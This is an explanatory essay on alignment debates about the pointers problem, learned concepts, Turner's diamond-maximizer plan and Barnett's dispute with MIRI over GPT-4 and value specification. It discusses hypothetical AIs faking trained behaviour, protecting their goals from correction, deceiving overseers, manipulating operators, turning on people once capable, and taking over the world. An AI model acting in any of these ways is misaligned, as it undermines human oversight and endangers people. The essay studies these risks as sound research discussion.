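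Wentworth models a person as an ideal agent who maximizes expected utility, with a utility function that takes these latent variables as inputs. To help that person, an AI has to find what the variables correspond to in the world or in its own world model, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem. Sometimes they correspond to nothing. A person may care about the happiness of ghosts, and then it is unclear what the AI should do. Trees are easier, and diamond is like them, because what someone learns from examining one example helps to predict others, and even an alien with a very different view of the world could notice the pattern.

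In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank any world low if they notice mass graves in it, usually in a picture of a news report. But they miss the killings in worlds where no such picture comes up, so the AI might conclude that people want genocide kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would not be enough, because they can't foresee all the effects and may not have the concepts to understand some actions at all, just as someone in the Middle Ages could not have understood genetic engineering.

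If the AI uses a person's world model, it inherits that person's mistakes, but if it uses its own, the things the person cares about may not appear in it. Learning does not automatically solve this problem, because it is unclear what the AI should learn until someone specifies what would count as a match between the two models.

### A predictor with no concepts

In a comment on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Wentworth used the same idea to explain why GPT-4's sensible answers about ethics had not impressed people who think as MIRI does. He described a system with unlimited computing power that simulates the universe at the level of basic physics, from an enormous number of starting conditions. It gives more weight to the simulations that match the data it receives and uses them to predict what comes next. Given half of a conversation about a moral dilemma, it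 would complete the conversation much as a person would, and probably better than GPT-4.

Yet this system represents only particles and has no concept of human values. Finding those values among the simulated particles would be as hard as finding them among the real ones. Wentworth concluded that good answers reveal almost nothing about the hard part of alignment. For that, a mind needs an internal concept that matches the human one, in a form its other parts can refer to, and its search for plans has to aim at that concept. Unlike the simulator, a mind built around human-like concepts might need only a small change to be aimed at one of them.

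The example proves that a system can give good answers without having the concept. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4, which has far too little computing power to simulate particles. A network of limited size has to summarize, and a reusable summary of what people want would help it predict many kinds of text. Good answers from such a network are therefore some evidence that it contains useful concepts, but they don't show what form the concepts take or whether a system could be made to pursue what they describe.

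Wentworth agreed that looking inside networks could provide relevant evidence. He mentioned work in which Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, redirected a maze-solving network by altering its internal workings. But he thought people with MIRI's views would give such results little weight, because they expect AI systems to change drastically as they become more capable.

### Do networks and people share concepts?

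The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the idea that many different learners will arrive at similar concepts, because the same few summaries of the world are useful to all of them. If this is true of diamond, designers could expect to find the concept in any capable network and wouldn't have to build it by hand.

Some of the best evidence comes from comparing networks. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris studied models that turn text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They trained a translator between different models' lists without giving it any examples of the same text in both. It worked well even when the models had different designs and training data, which would be very surprising if each model had organized meaning in its own way. But all of these models learned from human writing, so they may resemble each other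 because people had already sorted the world into concepts for them. We therefore can't infer from this result what a system would learn from raw physical data.

The match with people is looser. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Jurafsky, LeCun and colleagues compared language models with data from classic psychology experiments on how people sort things into categories. The models' groupings broadly agreed with people's, but the models were much worse at capturing which members of a category people find most typical, such as robins rather than penguins among birds. An agent that optimizes hard will look for the best examples of diamonds, and it can disagree with people about which stones those are even if it agrees with them about nearly every ordinary diamond.

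Finding the concepts is also difficult. The hope on Arbital was that hypotheses would be written in a language so transparent that designers could look through a list of the agent's categories and find diamond, perhaps as number 803,844. The nearest thing today is a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into a long list of features, many of which people can label. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose ran this tool more than once on the same language model, changing only the tool's random starting point. In one case, with about 131,000 features per list, only 30% were shared across runs. This may be a fault in the tool rather than the network, but researchers don't yet have a settled list in which to look up "diamond".

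Capable systems may also have concepts that people lack. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim gives the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Players can explain the move in retrospect, but Kim says they don't know how to generalize it. Kim expects unwelcome surprises to come from concepts that only machines have. People can learn some of these concepts, though. In a 2025 paper on the chess program AlphaZero, Schut, Kim and colleagues extracted concepts from the program and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then got better at solving positions of that kind.

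Yudkowsky gave a more specific forecast in a discussion with Wentworth. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects an AI's concepts about action to match human ones less well, and the worst match to be in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, "easy to understand" is reflective because it depends on who is trying to understand. He considers human values and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective too.

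Others in that discussion replied that an AI has to predict people, and that a concept of what people value helps with this even if the AI never applies it to itself. Wentworth thought that "easy for a human to understand" might well be such a concept. It seems right to me that the AI would know these things, but it would know human values as facts about humans and would have no reason to use them when making its own choices.

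If Yudkowsky's forecast is correct, diamond is about the most favourable example possible, because it is a physical substance that any good chemist would need a concept of, whatever the chemist was like. Finding a good concept of diamond in a network would therefore be only modest evidence that the network had a good concept of human values.

### Turner's plan for a diamond-making AI

An AI could still have the concept without acting on it. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) describes how ordinary deep learning might produce an AI that does both. Turner draws on shard theory, which holds that training builds many separate influences on a system's decisions, called shards, each active in certain situations. A simple example is a person's urge to eat ice cream when they see it.

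In the plan, a large network first learns about the world by predicting data, including plenty about diamonds, and then learns to control a robot by imitating people. The designers then reward it for approaching diamonds. They also swap the diamonds for other objects and penalize it for approaching those, so that it doesn't learn to seek out all shiny objects. Turner wants this done early, before the system can recognize that the designers are training it and fake the behavior they reward. Since the system already has a concept of diamond, the easiest way for training to change it is probably to link that concept to approaching.

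The tasks then get harder, from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and then solving increasingly difficult real-world mazes, and each ends with a reward beside a diamond. The designers also offer gambles, for example penalizing the system for taking two certain diamonds and rewarding it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average. This pushes it towards wanting more diamonds and not just some. Eventually it understands its own training well enough to protect its interest in diamonds from further changes. In Turner's story it then takes over the world, kills everyone and makes a great many diamonds, which counts as success for this exercise.

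Turner does not define diamond in this plan. The system aims at typical diamonds, as its own concept represents them, and questions about purity never need an exact answer. Turner also wasn't trying to build a true maximizer. He thinks an agent devoted to a single quantity would be extremely hard to produce, and that MIRI should not have chosen that problem to work on.

He does list a version of the atoms-to-nuclei problem among his open questions. An AI that thinks of itself as a robot may discover that it is a program spread across a building full of servers. If it values being *near* diamonds, it is unclear what it should do next.

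### Soares's reply

Soares answered in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He argued that training that focused only on diamonds would never teach a system to think, while training that did require thinking would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory well. Even the diamond-related goals might turn out to be about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. When the system later resolved the conflicts among these goals, small details could decide which survived. Soares expected the system to eventually fill the universe with something other than diamond.

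Turner replied that his harder tasks do require thought, and that other goals can exist alongside an interest in diamonds without replacing it. He agreed that getting the right shard to form was one of the main ways the plan could fail, but saw this as a research question. On the final step, he asked why a system with a strong interest in diamonds would agree to a plan that produced none.

That last argument is good, but it applies to whatever the system happens to value, including a wrong goal. Suppose the designers train the system on 1,000 stones they believe are diamonds, but 20 are cubic zirconia. A system that seeks real diamonds will miss the reward for those 20, while one that seeks whatever the designers believe are diamonds will collect the reward for all 1,000. Training then slightly favours the wrong goal, and a system with that goal would defend it for the reason Turner gives.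 Bensinger has made a related argument, also using diamonds, that training does not correct a wrong goal the way it corrects a wrong belief.

Soares and Turner also wanted different things from an answer. Soares objected that Turner's plan, even if it worked a little, wouldn't teach anyone how to aim an idealized mind with unlimited computing power at a goal. Turner considers unlimited computing power a distraction, and pointed out that people can train excellent vision systems without knowing how they work inside. His plan doesn't provide a theory of how goals refer to the world, but it might not need one to produce a machine that makes a lot of diamonds.

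### What remains of the puzzle

For ordinary purposes, a learned concept can recognize diamond and probably handle most of the rebinding too. A network trained on text about both atoms and nuclei doesn't need anyone to translate between them. This is a real improvement over the hand-written rule, which failed at the first discovery its author hadn't anticipated.

It helps much less with maximization. A concept learned from typical diamonds has only been tested on things that people have photographed or written about, but a powerful search would consider arrangements of matter that nobody has seen. Some of these might fit the learned concept better than any real diamond. Turner's plan reduces this danger by not requiring maximization, so how serious the danger is depends on whether capable agents end up maximizing anyway.

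The concept also doesn't by itself make the network pursue diamonds. A language model can explain how to grow diamonds in a laboratory, but it won't tend to grow any unless something connects that knowledge to its choices. Turner proposed using rewards to make that connection, but neither he nor Soares had an experiment to show whether it would last. A commenter on Soares's post suggested training a million such agents with slightly different rewards, and trying bananas and chairs as well as diamonds, to learn what makes an agent adopt a goal. The commenter added that without a reliable way to look inside the agents, the ones that seemed to care most about diamonds might just be the best at deceiving.

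## What did Barnett claim in 2023, and how did MIRI's researchers reply?

People had been arguing about GPT-4 and MIRI for months before Barnett published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, and he thought both sides were partly wrong. Near the start of the post, he gave what he called a rough caricature of the usual argument. In it, critics say that Yudkowsky's story about the burning building made common sense sound very hard to give to a machine, and that MIRI should become more hopeful because GPT-4 has common sense. MIRI's researchers reply that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values. They say that aiming an AI at any chosen target is about 99% of the problem, and picking the right target is the other 1%.

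Barnett agreed that MIRI's researchers had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, and said it was a straw man to claim otherwise. He also said he was not arguing that GPT-4 cared about human values. When Wentworth posted an explanation of MIRI's position, Barnett replied that he had avoided arguing that alignment was easy. He said inner alignment was still unsolved and seemed to be the hard part.

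Barnett argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does and to get an AI to care about maximizing that function. He thought GPT-4 had shown that the function was easier to get than MIRI had suggested, so MIRI's researchers should consider alignment as a whole somewhat easier than before.

### A function that people can query

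Barnett took his definition of value identification, which he also called value specification, from Arbital, where it is the problem of "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from ..." He added in a footnote that a solution would be an explicit function that a programmer could write into a computer, and whose judgements of outcomes match those of ordinary people fairly well.

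Barnett distinguished having such a function from having a system that understands human values, since the system can keep its understanding to itself or lie about it. If engineers had 10,000 descriptions of ways a rescue could end and wanted to know which ones people would welcome, they could score them all with the function, but they would learn nothing from a superintelligence that understood rescues and refused to talk. Barnett added that engineers could in principle connect such a function to a general-purpose maximizer and get a benevolent AI, though he didn't think anyone knew how to build that maximizer safely.

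Barnett also compared two ways that giving someone instructions can fail. The instructions may not capture what their author wants, or they may capture it perfectly but the person may not want to obey. He believed MIRI had worried about both, and he quoted several of its older texts as evidence.

Barnett's post also describes the function as one that "can be optimized safely", which is a much stricter requirement than matching ordinary judgement. A function could match people's judgement of every outcome they have considered and still give its highest score to a horrible one they haven't. When Barnett quoted the same passage in a reply to Yudkowsky, the phrase about safe optimization wasn't there, so he may have added it later. Much of his disagreement with Soares depends on which requirement a solution has to meet.

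### GPT-4 as evidence

Barnett's evidence came from ordinary use of GPT-4. It generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. It could tell good outcomes from bad ones, at least when someone described them in text, and it usually did what its users meant rather than what they literally typed. Barnett gave no test scores. His observations show that GPT-4 is very unlike the Outcome Pump, but not how often it misjudges strange cases or how it would behave if another system were searching for its mistakes.

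Barnett's observation about instructions also doesn't fit neatly with the rest of his argument. The function he defined only evaluates outcomes, whereas carrying out an instruction is an action. One commenter thought the observation was the stronger part of his case. But it looks like evidence about what a system is trying to do, and Barnett had said he was making no claim about whether GPT-4 cared.

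Barnett said that GPT-4 was probably on a path towards an adequate solution to value specification, not that it had already solved it. By adequate, he meant "about as good as humans". He expected people would soon be able to show a successor to GPT-4 pictures as well as text, ask whether an outcome was good, and use the answers as a human value function.

Barnett anticipated the objection that human-level judgement would not be good enough. He pointed out that in the burning-building essay, the judgements a wish has to contain are the ones the wisher would make, and these are already in the wisher's brain. He read coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's more demanding target, as something to hope for if every other part of alignment went well. As support, he quoted Yudkowsky's statement that by alignment he meant only getting an AI that doesn't kill practically everyone, not matching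 human values exactly.

In another footnote, Barnett predicted that AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do, and said he was interested in making the prediction precise and betting on it with anyone who doubted it. He didn't think such doubt was very credible by 2023, unless a pause slowed AI down. In the comments, he extended the offer to anyone at MIRI. But MIRI's researchers mostly questioned whether the result would matter, which a bet on the prediction couldn't settle.

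Barnett concluded that value identification was easier than MIRI had portrayed it, though not completely solved, and that near-future AIs would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. In his view, complexity of value showed only that an AI would have to learn human values, because nobody could write them out by hand. He ended by saying that MIRI's current arguments mattered far more than any mistakes it had made ten years earlier.

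### Linch's hundred-line program

Barnett's post now links to a summary by another LessWrong user, Linch, which Barnett says he largely agrees with. Linch first considered how uncertain people in 2000 should have been about the complexity of human values. At one extreme, a fairly simple mathematical statement might capture them. At the other, specifying them might take a simulation of many people deliberating together, and a small error in the simulation might destroy almost everything of value.

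Linch then imagined someone in 2000 learning that a 100-line Python program could specify human values perfectly. That person should conclude that human values were not so complex after all. The program would not solve alignment, because training might still produce an AI that pursued something else that happened to score well. But if researchers also solved inner alignment, they could "just" train a superintelligence to optimize the program's output.

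According to Linch, people had such a program by 2023, with some relaxations. It was somewhere in GPT-4's weights rather than in 100 lines of code. It was also imperfect, and understood human values about as well as someone at the 85th percentile of humanity.

Relaxing the length requirement makes a big difference, because a 100-line program would prove that human values are simple, while finding them somewhere inside a model as enormous as GPT-4 proves much less. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had traced human values to evolution, and so to the human genome. By that commenter's estimate, GPT-4 is about 1,000 times bigger than the genome, so nobody who accepted Yudkowsky's account should be surprised that the values fit inside it. It would be more surprising if a model much smaller than the genome represented them accurately.

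Barnett later said his main point was that developers now had an explicit representation of human values that took little compute to run, not that those values were simple. They could use it to give a system accurate feedback during training, where they had previously relied on poor substitutes. This is a better argument than the one from simplicity because it holds however many bits human values take up, but it requires the representation to stay accurate when developers train another system against it.

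### Yudkowsky on prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have difficulty predicting something like which answers people would give a thumbs-up. He wrote that anyone who had concluded otherwise from a close reading of his old work should start again. He considered it theoretically straightforward to get an AI to model the world accurately, even if it takes engineers a great deal of work, but theoretically hard to shape what the AI prefers. He saw GPT-4's good answers about ethics as progress only in prediction.

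Yudkowsky then said that his argument about complexity of value concerned how much has to go into an AI's preferences. Barnett's readers might instead think the argument was that an AI will struggle to work out what people wish for because wishes are complex. Yudkowsky said that nobody has a reliable way of putting *anything* into an AI's preferences, and that trying to do so becomes more dangerous when there is a lot to put in.

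Some invented numbers show how size could matter. Suppose a training method gets each independent feature of a goal right 99% of the time:

chance that the whole goal is right = 0.99^(number of features)

With one feature the chance is 99%, with 100 it is about 37%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.004%. The result depends heavily on the features being independent. If a network has a single concept that covers most of them, training might get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong.

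Barnett answered that a goal can refer to a complex thing without spelling it out. If a program can call a function that encodes human values, the AI only has to care about maximizing *that function*, which takes far less to specify than the function's contents. In the numerical example, this would reduce the number of features from 1,000 to a few. Barnett acknowledged that getting the AI to care about even those few would still be an unsolved problem.

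Yudkowsky compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. A working machine might well use good bearings, but bearing friction is not what stops people from building one, so better bearings are no reason to expect success. The comparison overstates his argument, because physics rules out perpetual motion, while nobody has shown that giving an AI chosen preferences is impossible. But it does explain how Yudkowsky could accept everything Barnett said about GPT-4's answers and still not become much more hopeful.

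Several commenters doubted that prediction and preference are so clearly separate in a language model. One argued that GPT-4 is useful because, for a system of its kind, predicting what people want and providing it are in a sense the same activity. The commenter added that children learn morals partly in a similar way, by learning to predict how others will react and letting those predictions guide their actions. Another said that calling GPT-4 merely a predictor was a strong claim about its internal structure, and that the fact that it was trained to predict didn't establish that claim.

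A more sceptical participant argued that when someone asks a model for a dangerous recipe, whether it refuses depends mostly on its first word, such as "Sorry" or "Here". Whatever motivates the choice must therefore fit into a single pass through the network, whereas a person might think about who was asking, what was at stake and whether to reconsider. This was a reasonable argument for doubting that GPT-4 had motives like a human's, but it applies less well to newer models that reason at length before they answer.

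### Soares on what is worth optimizing for

Soares at first misunderstood Barnett the same way Yudkowsky did. In the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he wrote that he had never meant to say AI would have trouble understanding human values. Barnett replied that he had never accused Soares of saying so. Soares apologized for making Barnett repeat himself, but said he still only partly understood why it should matter that GPT-4 could answer ethical questions about as well as it did other things.

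Soares tried to reconstruct Barnett's argument with an example in which Alice is in labour and needs to get to hospital, but the car has a flat tyre. He suggested that perhaps Barnett thought Soares had expected it to take a lot of work to get a sensible answer from an AI. On this reading, GPT-4 gives one as a by-product of normal training, so human values must be fairly easy to extract from human data. They would then be less like random noise and more like diamond, a concept that a learner picks up readily. Barnett said this was the closest of Soares's readings to his own argument.

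Soares still disagreed. He said the hard part of value specification had always been identifying concepts that remain good targets when something powerful optimizes for them, rather than knowing to call an ambulance for Alice. He didn't think an AI needed to be a better ethicist than people, but he argued that people's answers to dilemmas contain only a little of what they would use to work out which futures are good. The rest, he said, is in how they reflect, resolve inner conflicts and cope with big changes in how they understand the world.

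For this reason he distinguished between trusting a person and trusting a concept copied out of that person. He suspected that some people could create a very good future if they were uploaded to a computer and could make many copies of themselves. But he expected a bad result if researchers found the part of a brain, or of GPT-4, that seemed to represent "moral" and told a powerful optimizer to push in that direction. Unlike the uploaded people, who could notice a mistake and think again, the optimizer would keep pushing.

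Soares also remembered people from OpenAI or Anthropic suggesting, in late 2021 or early 2022, a test of whether language models had trouble with ethical questions. He recalled predicting that these would be no harder than other questions. If his memory is right, GPT-4's answers shouldn't have changed his mind much, because he already expected them. But this is evidence of what he expected shortly before GPT-4, while Barnett's claim was about what MIRI had written years earlier.

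Barnett thought Soares was underrating GPT-4, which could discuss much subtler moral questions than Alice's. He argued that if ordinary people could identify what was worth optimizing for, GPT-4 nearly could too. Soares replied that ordinary people couldn't, at least not directly or in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimizer. He thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by specifying a process for finding the answer. Barnett wanted to let future models use indirect methods too. Soares objected that small flaws in a model's understanding of how humans reflect could lead to large differences in what it recommended.

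Barnett asked for something that people could do but models would not be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares at first declined because he thought the request rested on a misunderstanding. He later suggested training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the upcoming multimodal models to come up with an idea like coherent extrapolated volition on their own. He said this test was only loosely related to the ability he cared about, since it would mostly show whether a model could have deep and original thoughts.

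### Bensinger's reply, before and after the clarification

Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one and offered others in which MIRI had said the opposite. He also complained that Arbital's page on value identification, the source of Barnett's definition, was only three sentences long, and he couldn't tell whether "pinpointing" valuable outcomes to an agent meant getting them into its beliefs or into its goals. If it meant goals, the problem Barnett called value identification included making the agent care about those outcomes, and GPT-4's answers would not come close to solving it.

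Barnett restated his claim that MIRI had said it would be hard to specify an explicit function that people could consult and whose judgements matched those of ordinary humans. Bensinger said he now saw how this differed from the claim that AI would be bad at language. He did not think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the alignment problem, and he didn't expect having one to solve much of it.

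Bensinger's reply engages most closely with Barnett's thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares had first denied something that Barnett also denied, whereas Bensinger disputed what Barnett had actually claimed about MIRI's past. Bensinger's position can be checked against the written record.

Another question in the thread was what people would gain from an AI that reasons about morality as well as a human, since humans can already do that. Barnett said he was primarily arguing that specifying human values looked easier than MIRI's past comments had suggested, and that whether such an AI would help was a separate question. This supports his historical claim but leaves a gap in the post's conclusion, because a task can turn out easier than expected without making alignment easier if nobody needed to do it. Lauro Langosco, another commenter, asked Barnett for one way the full problem had become easier.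 Barnett's best answer, in another part of the thread, was that a good value function is roughly what developers need for a good reward model, which they could use to train other systems.

### Where they talked past each other

The commenter's summary that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate also included a deliberately simplified version of each position. It described Yudkowsky as saying that human values are complex and therefore a small target, so an AI won't come to care about them by chance. It described Barnett as saying that there is now a very short way to point at roughly the right values, because a piece of code can call GPT and ask it what is good.

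The two sides agree on more than they seemed to. Both accept that human values are complex, that an AI has to be aimed at them, and that GPT-4 can describe them fairly well. They disagree about whether a short instruction to consult GPT-4 makes it any easier to aim an AI at those values. Someone objected that an instruction to call a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good would also be short.

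The summary leaves out a disagreement about what "human values" means. A commenter who had read the whole thread noticed two definitions in use. Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people report when asked what they value or would do in various situations, while MIRI meant something closer to what people would arrive at after an idealized process of reflection, as in coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can supply reported values, and the commenter pointed out that a random person can too, but neither can be relied on to supply the idealized kind.

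This helps explain why people argued over how good a solution had to be. Vaniver, another LessWrong user, thought "pretty good" moral judgement would be too low a standard for a system with great power, and considered this the crux. Someone else suspected MIRI's defenders of switching between two claims. The defenders said a superhuman AI would need far better judgement than people have, but their example was a device that couldn't get somebody's mother out of a building. Someone on MIRI's side rejected the whole framing, replying that a correctable AI would be good enough if it built the technology for copying human brains into computers and then shut itself down, and that such an AI might never have to think about ethics.

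Barnett asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who became godlike would destroy the world despite the best intentions. Vaniver answered "probably yes", because a good neighbour is not automatically a good judge or general, and people have had little practice at being a good god-emperor. This is a serious worry about power, but it applies to humans as much as to machines, and the burning-building story appears to be about something else.

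Barnett complained in an addendum that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had all read him as claiming that MIRI expected AI not to understand human values, although he had explicitly said he wasn't claiming this. Readers had upvoted all three replies anyway. One commenter replied that the mistake was understandable because Barnett's actual claim was so close to the one he disowned. That commenter had also skipped over the point about AI being willing to report what it knows, and still didn't see why Barnett considered it so important.

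Barnett seems to have misread Soares's phrase "concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for" as a demand for subtler moral judgement, and he answered that GPT-4 was subtle. Soares was asking for a target that would still be worth pursuing under heavy optimization, and a model could discuss moral nuances without providing one.

### What each side conceded

Barnett admitted that he might have misinterpreted some of Yudkowsky's comments, and he offered to correct specific examples. He accepted that a function as good as human judgement might contain strange bugs that only extreme optimization would expose, so people would still need ways to supervise systems more capable than themselves. He later took part of the blame for the misreadings of his post.

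Yudkowsky conceded that he had not expected GPT-4. He said the steps along the way are harder to predict than the endpoint, so MIRI's older explanations had not been worded to prevent misreadings by people who had seen such a system. He saw a *small* reason for hope in the possibility that language models would be central to advanced AI, because English sentences might then play an essential part in how it thinks. But he did not want to put a model's picture of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather aim for something like corrigibility or low impact, which he thought were missing from the training data because humans don't have such values. A commenter replied that people do write about corrigibility and low impact, so a model could learn the concepts anyway.

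Soares conceded more about specification than either of his colleagues. He called getting the right values into an AI's goals a real problem, but recalled guessing that being able to aim the AI at anything was at least 80% of the whole problem. He also said he did not think value learning was all that hard if indirect methods worked, and he guessed that they were the right general approach. Barnett quoted an earlier remark in which Soares agreed that one possible reason for pessimism, that an AI might develop with hardly any exposure to humanity, did not apply to language models. These concessions move him closer to Barnett on how hard specification is, though he never said that GPT-4 had persuaded him.

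### From judging outcomes to following instructions

Barnett restated his argument a year after the post and said it had been a mistake to reply within MIRI's framing. He now focused on models' behavior, arguing that they mostly do what their users intend instead of rigidly pursuing a flawed goal.

In another LessWrong exchange, he described a conversation he kept having. He would say that language models follow people's intended instructions, and the other person would answer that nobody had ever doubted AI would *understand* those instructions. He would explain that he meant the models' behaviour, and the other person would repeat the answer.

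One critic instead told Barnett that people who worried about AI had expected good behaviour from systems too weak to seize power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the critic said, had predicted that AI would seem safer as it got smarter, until it was capable enough to turn on people. Barnett replied that this would be a good rebuttal only if current models were pretending to be helpful, which he didn't believe. The critic didn't think they were plotting either, but argued that a model could sincerely try to please its users and still have slightly wrong values, which would become dangerous only once it was intelligent enough to find an unwelcome way to satisfy those values.

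Barnett and the critic agreed that AI had gained broad knowledge of the world before it gained much ability to pursue long-term goals, and that this order was probably good for alignment research. They also agreed that the models of the time were only slightly agentic. Barnett expected models to become much more agentic within a few years while still accepting correction and shutdown about as readily. The critic thought current training methods would probably fail to preserve that.

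## Did MIRI once say that specifying values was itself hard?

Barnett and MIRI's researchers both quoted MIRI's old writings, and each side thought the other had misread them. Many passages don't separate knowing human values, specifying them and caring about them, largely because MIRI usually had in mind an AI that would pursue whatever function its programmers gave it. If programmers specify the wrong values for such an AI, they have also failed to make it care about the right things.

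### The early essays

The 2007 essay on wishes is mainly about specification. The Outcome Pump has no mind, so the user has to describe a good rescue in a form the device can use. But Yudkowsky also wrote that a genie can grant wishes safely only if it shares the values behind them, which is a claim about the genie's motives. He didn't suggest that an intelligent machine would fail to work out what the user meant.

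In 2012, Muehlhauser and Helm described human values as difficult to specify. They were discussing an AI that would want whatever its utility function scored highly, so they had little reason to treat getting the AI to care about those values as a separate problem.

By 2013, Yudkowsky had set out five theses about advanced AI, including complexity of value, and drawn from them a lemma he called the "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness". It holds that building a Friendly AI, his term for one whose goals are good for people, takes much more work than building just any AI, though not an unlimited amount. Barnett cites the lemma in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* to show that MIRI used complexity of value as a reason to think alignment was hard. The lemma does show that, but it doesn't specify whether the extra work would go into describing human values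 or into getting a complicated goal into an AI that already knew what people wanted.

### Bensinger's genie

In September 2013, Bensinger published "The genie knows, but doesn't care" as a follow-up to the wishes essay. He imagines asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. The machine understands him and has the power to do what he asked, and nobody built it to hate him, but it doesn't care what he meant.

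Bensinger was answering critics such as Richard Loosemore, who had argued that if an AI couldn't tell the difference between maximizing human pleasure and putting everyone on a dopamine drip, it would be too confused about everything else to be dangerous. Bensinger accepted that a superintelligence would understand the difference, and would probably understand people's wishes better than they did. But he denied that this understanding would change its goals.

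He then compared three routes to a safe AI:

- **Route A:** Programmers solve the problem of meaning in general, build an AI that follows the real meaning of instructions, and tell it to satisfy their preferences.
- **Route B:** Programmers solve the problem of preference in general and program the AI to find out what people prefer and satisfy it.
- **Route C:** Programmers work out human preferences themselves and write them into the AI.

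Language models are closest to route A, and several of Bensinger's objections to that route were about the difficulty of getting an AI to understand language. He wrote that an early AI might not understand even an instruction to start understanding what people mean. Meaning might be ten thousand separate problems instead of one. It might also be harder than ethics, or programmers might have to understand human values before they could solve it. Bensinger concluded that linguistic competence was not clearly the right target and "also isn't easy or solved".

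Another of his objections would apply however well the AI understood language. An AI that understands a command can still carry it out in many ways, and if it doesn't already care about what people value, it may give too little weight to the unstated goals behind the request.

The objection Bensinger discussed at most length was that programmers can't ask a superintelligence how to write the seed AI it will grow from. They therefore have to choose criteria for Friendliness using only their own understanding, and he thought a small mistake could lose the world. He described their task as pinpointing Friendliness among all possible utility functions. This is a specification problem, and he thought nobody had solved it.

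Barnett's reading of the essay depends on this part. He argues that the genie cares a great deal about the function its programmers gave it, and is indifferent only to what they intended. This fits the text, since Bensinger attributes the genie's indifference to its programmers giving it the wrong goal. A reader of Barnett's post replied that if this was the point, the essay's title was misleading, and that an argument about handwritten utility functions wouldn't apply to language models anyway.

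A passage near the end of the essay supports Barnett more directly. Bensinger was explaining why powerful AI might arrive before anyone knew how to make it Friendly. He thought it was easy to set up a process that rewards a machine for becoming smarter, but hard to set up one that rewards it for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. Rewarding correct answers requires some way to score them, which is close to Barnett's usable function. Developers now routinely use reward models to score answers, including those to ethical questions. But these scores reflect raters' judgments or written principles, and Bensinger may have meant answers too advanced for people to check.

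### The value learning paper

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) discussed specifying values together with getting a system to care about them. He imagined a superintelligence that tries to cure cancer and kidnaps people for its experiments, though it might know that nobody wanted this. He wrote that a safe system would need detailed information about what people value and would also have to be motivated by it.

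Most of the paper is about getting that information into a form the system can use. One of Soares's examples is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple program to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build an AI that causes as much recognized happiness as possible. Soares expected that AI to mass-produce cheap animatronic figures that looked happy.

Soares explained the failure with three quantities: how many human-shaped objects look happy, how large they are on average, and how much they matter morally. In ordinary life, nearly all of these objects are people about two metres tall, so counting happy-looking objects works well. But an AI can reach a much higher count by making the objects small, and the smallest ones that can imitate happiness have little moral worth. The recognizer doesn't measure size or moral worth, so the AI sacrifices both. Soares concluded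 that if values are as fragile as Yudkowsky had argued, specifying them by hand is "difficult if not impossible".

He then considered teaching values through labelled examples. Programmers might include happy people and suffering people but no happy-looking dolls, because it never occurred to them that a machine could confuse a doll with a person. The AI could ask about cases its examples didn't cover, but it might spend the first week asking about wind patterns and the second about elevation, and only ask whether brains mattered long after the programmers had lost interest.

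Soares noted that an AI with a good enough model of people might already have the data to work out that they care more about brains than breezes. He thought the hard part would be designing the AI to use this information correctly. One approach was to mark part of its world model as the model of its operator, write rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that part, and use those preferences to rate outcomes. In discussing this approach, a later version of the paper says that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task, a sentence Barnett quotes.

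The passage is some of the best evidence for Barnett's historical claim. In it, the AI already has the knowledge, and the remaining problem is to extract it in a form that can rate outcomes. GPT-4 does well on Soares's example, immediately giving the right answer when asked whether brains matter more than breezes. But Soares also wanted extraction to keep working as the AI's picture of its operator changed from a simple reward-seeker to a collection of cells and atoms. He also worried that the AI might manipulate the operator into preferences that were easier to satisfy. GPT-4's answers to ordinary questions provide little evidence about either problem.

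In 2023, Soares cited a warning in the paper's abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. He took it as support for his memory that he had never used "value learning" to mean that understanding was the hard part. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015) has a different warning, that a formal specification might fit human intentions poorly, so the one he cited probably comes from a 2016 revision. His memory still seems right, because the original introduction also makes the point he cited. This doesn't count against Barnett, who was talking about specification. At the end of the paper, Soares called successful value learning critically important because it could make success possible, while other precautions could only prevent disaster.

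### The research agendas

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls one of the main sections of MIRI's research agenda "The Value Learning Problem". A later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein), calls the corresponding section "Value Specification". Yudkowsky (2015) used a third name in *The Value Loading Problem*. MIRI's researchers used these names for overlapping problems, although the names sound like they describe different tasks. This probably made it harder for people to agree later about what MIRI had said.

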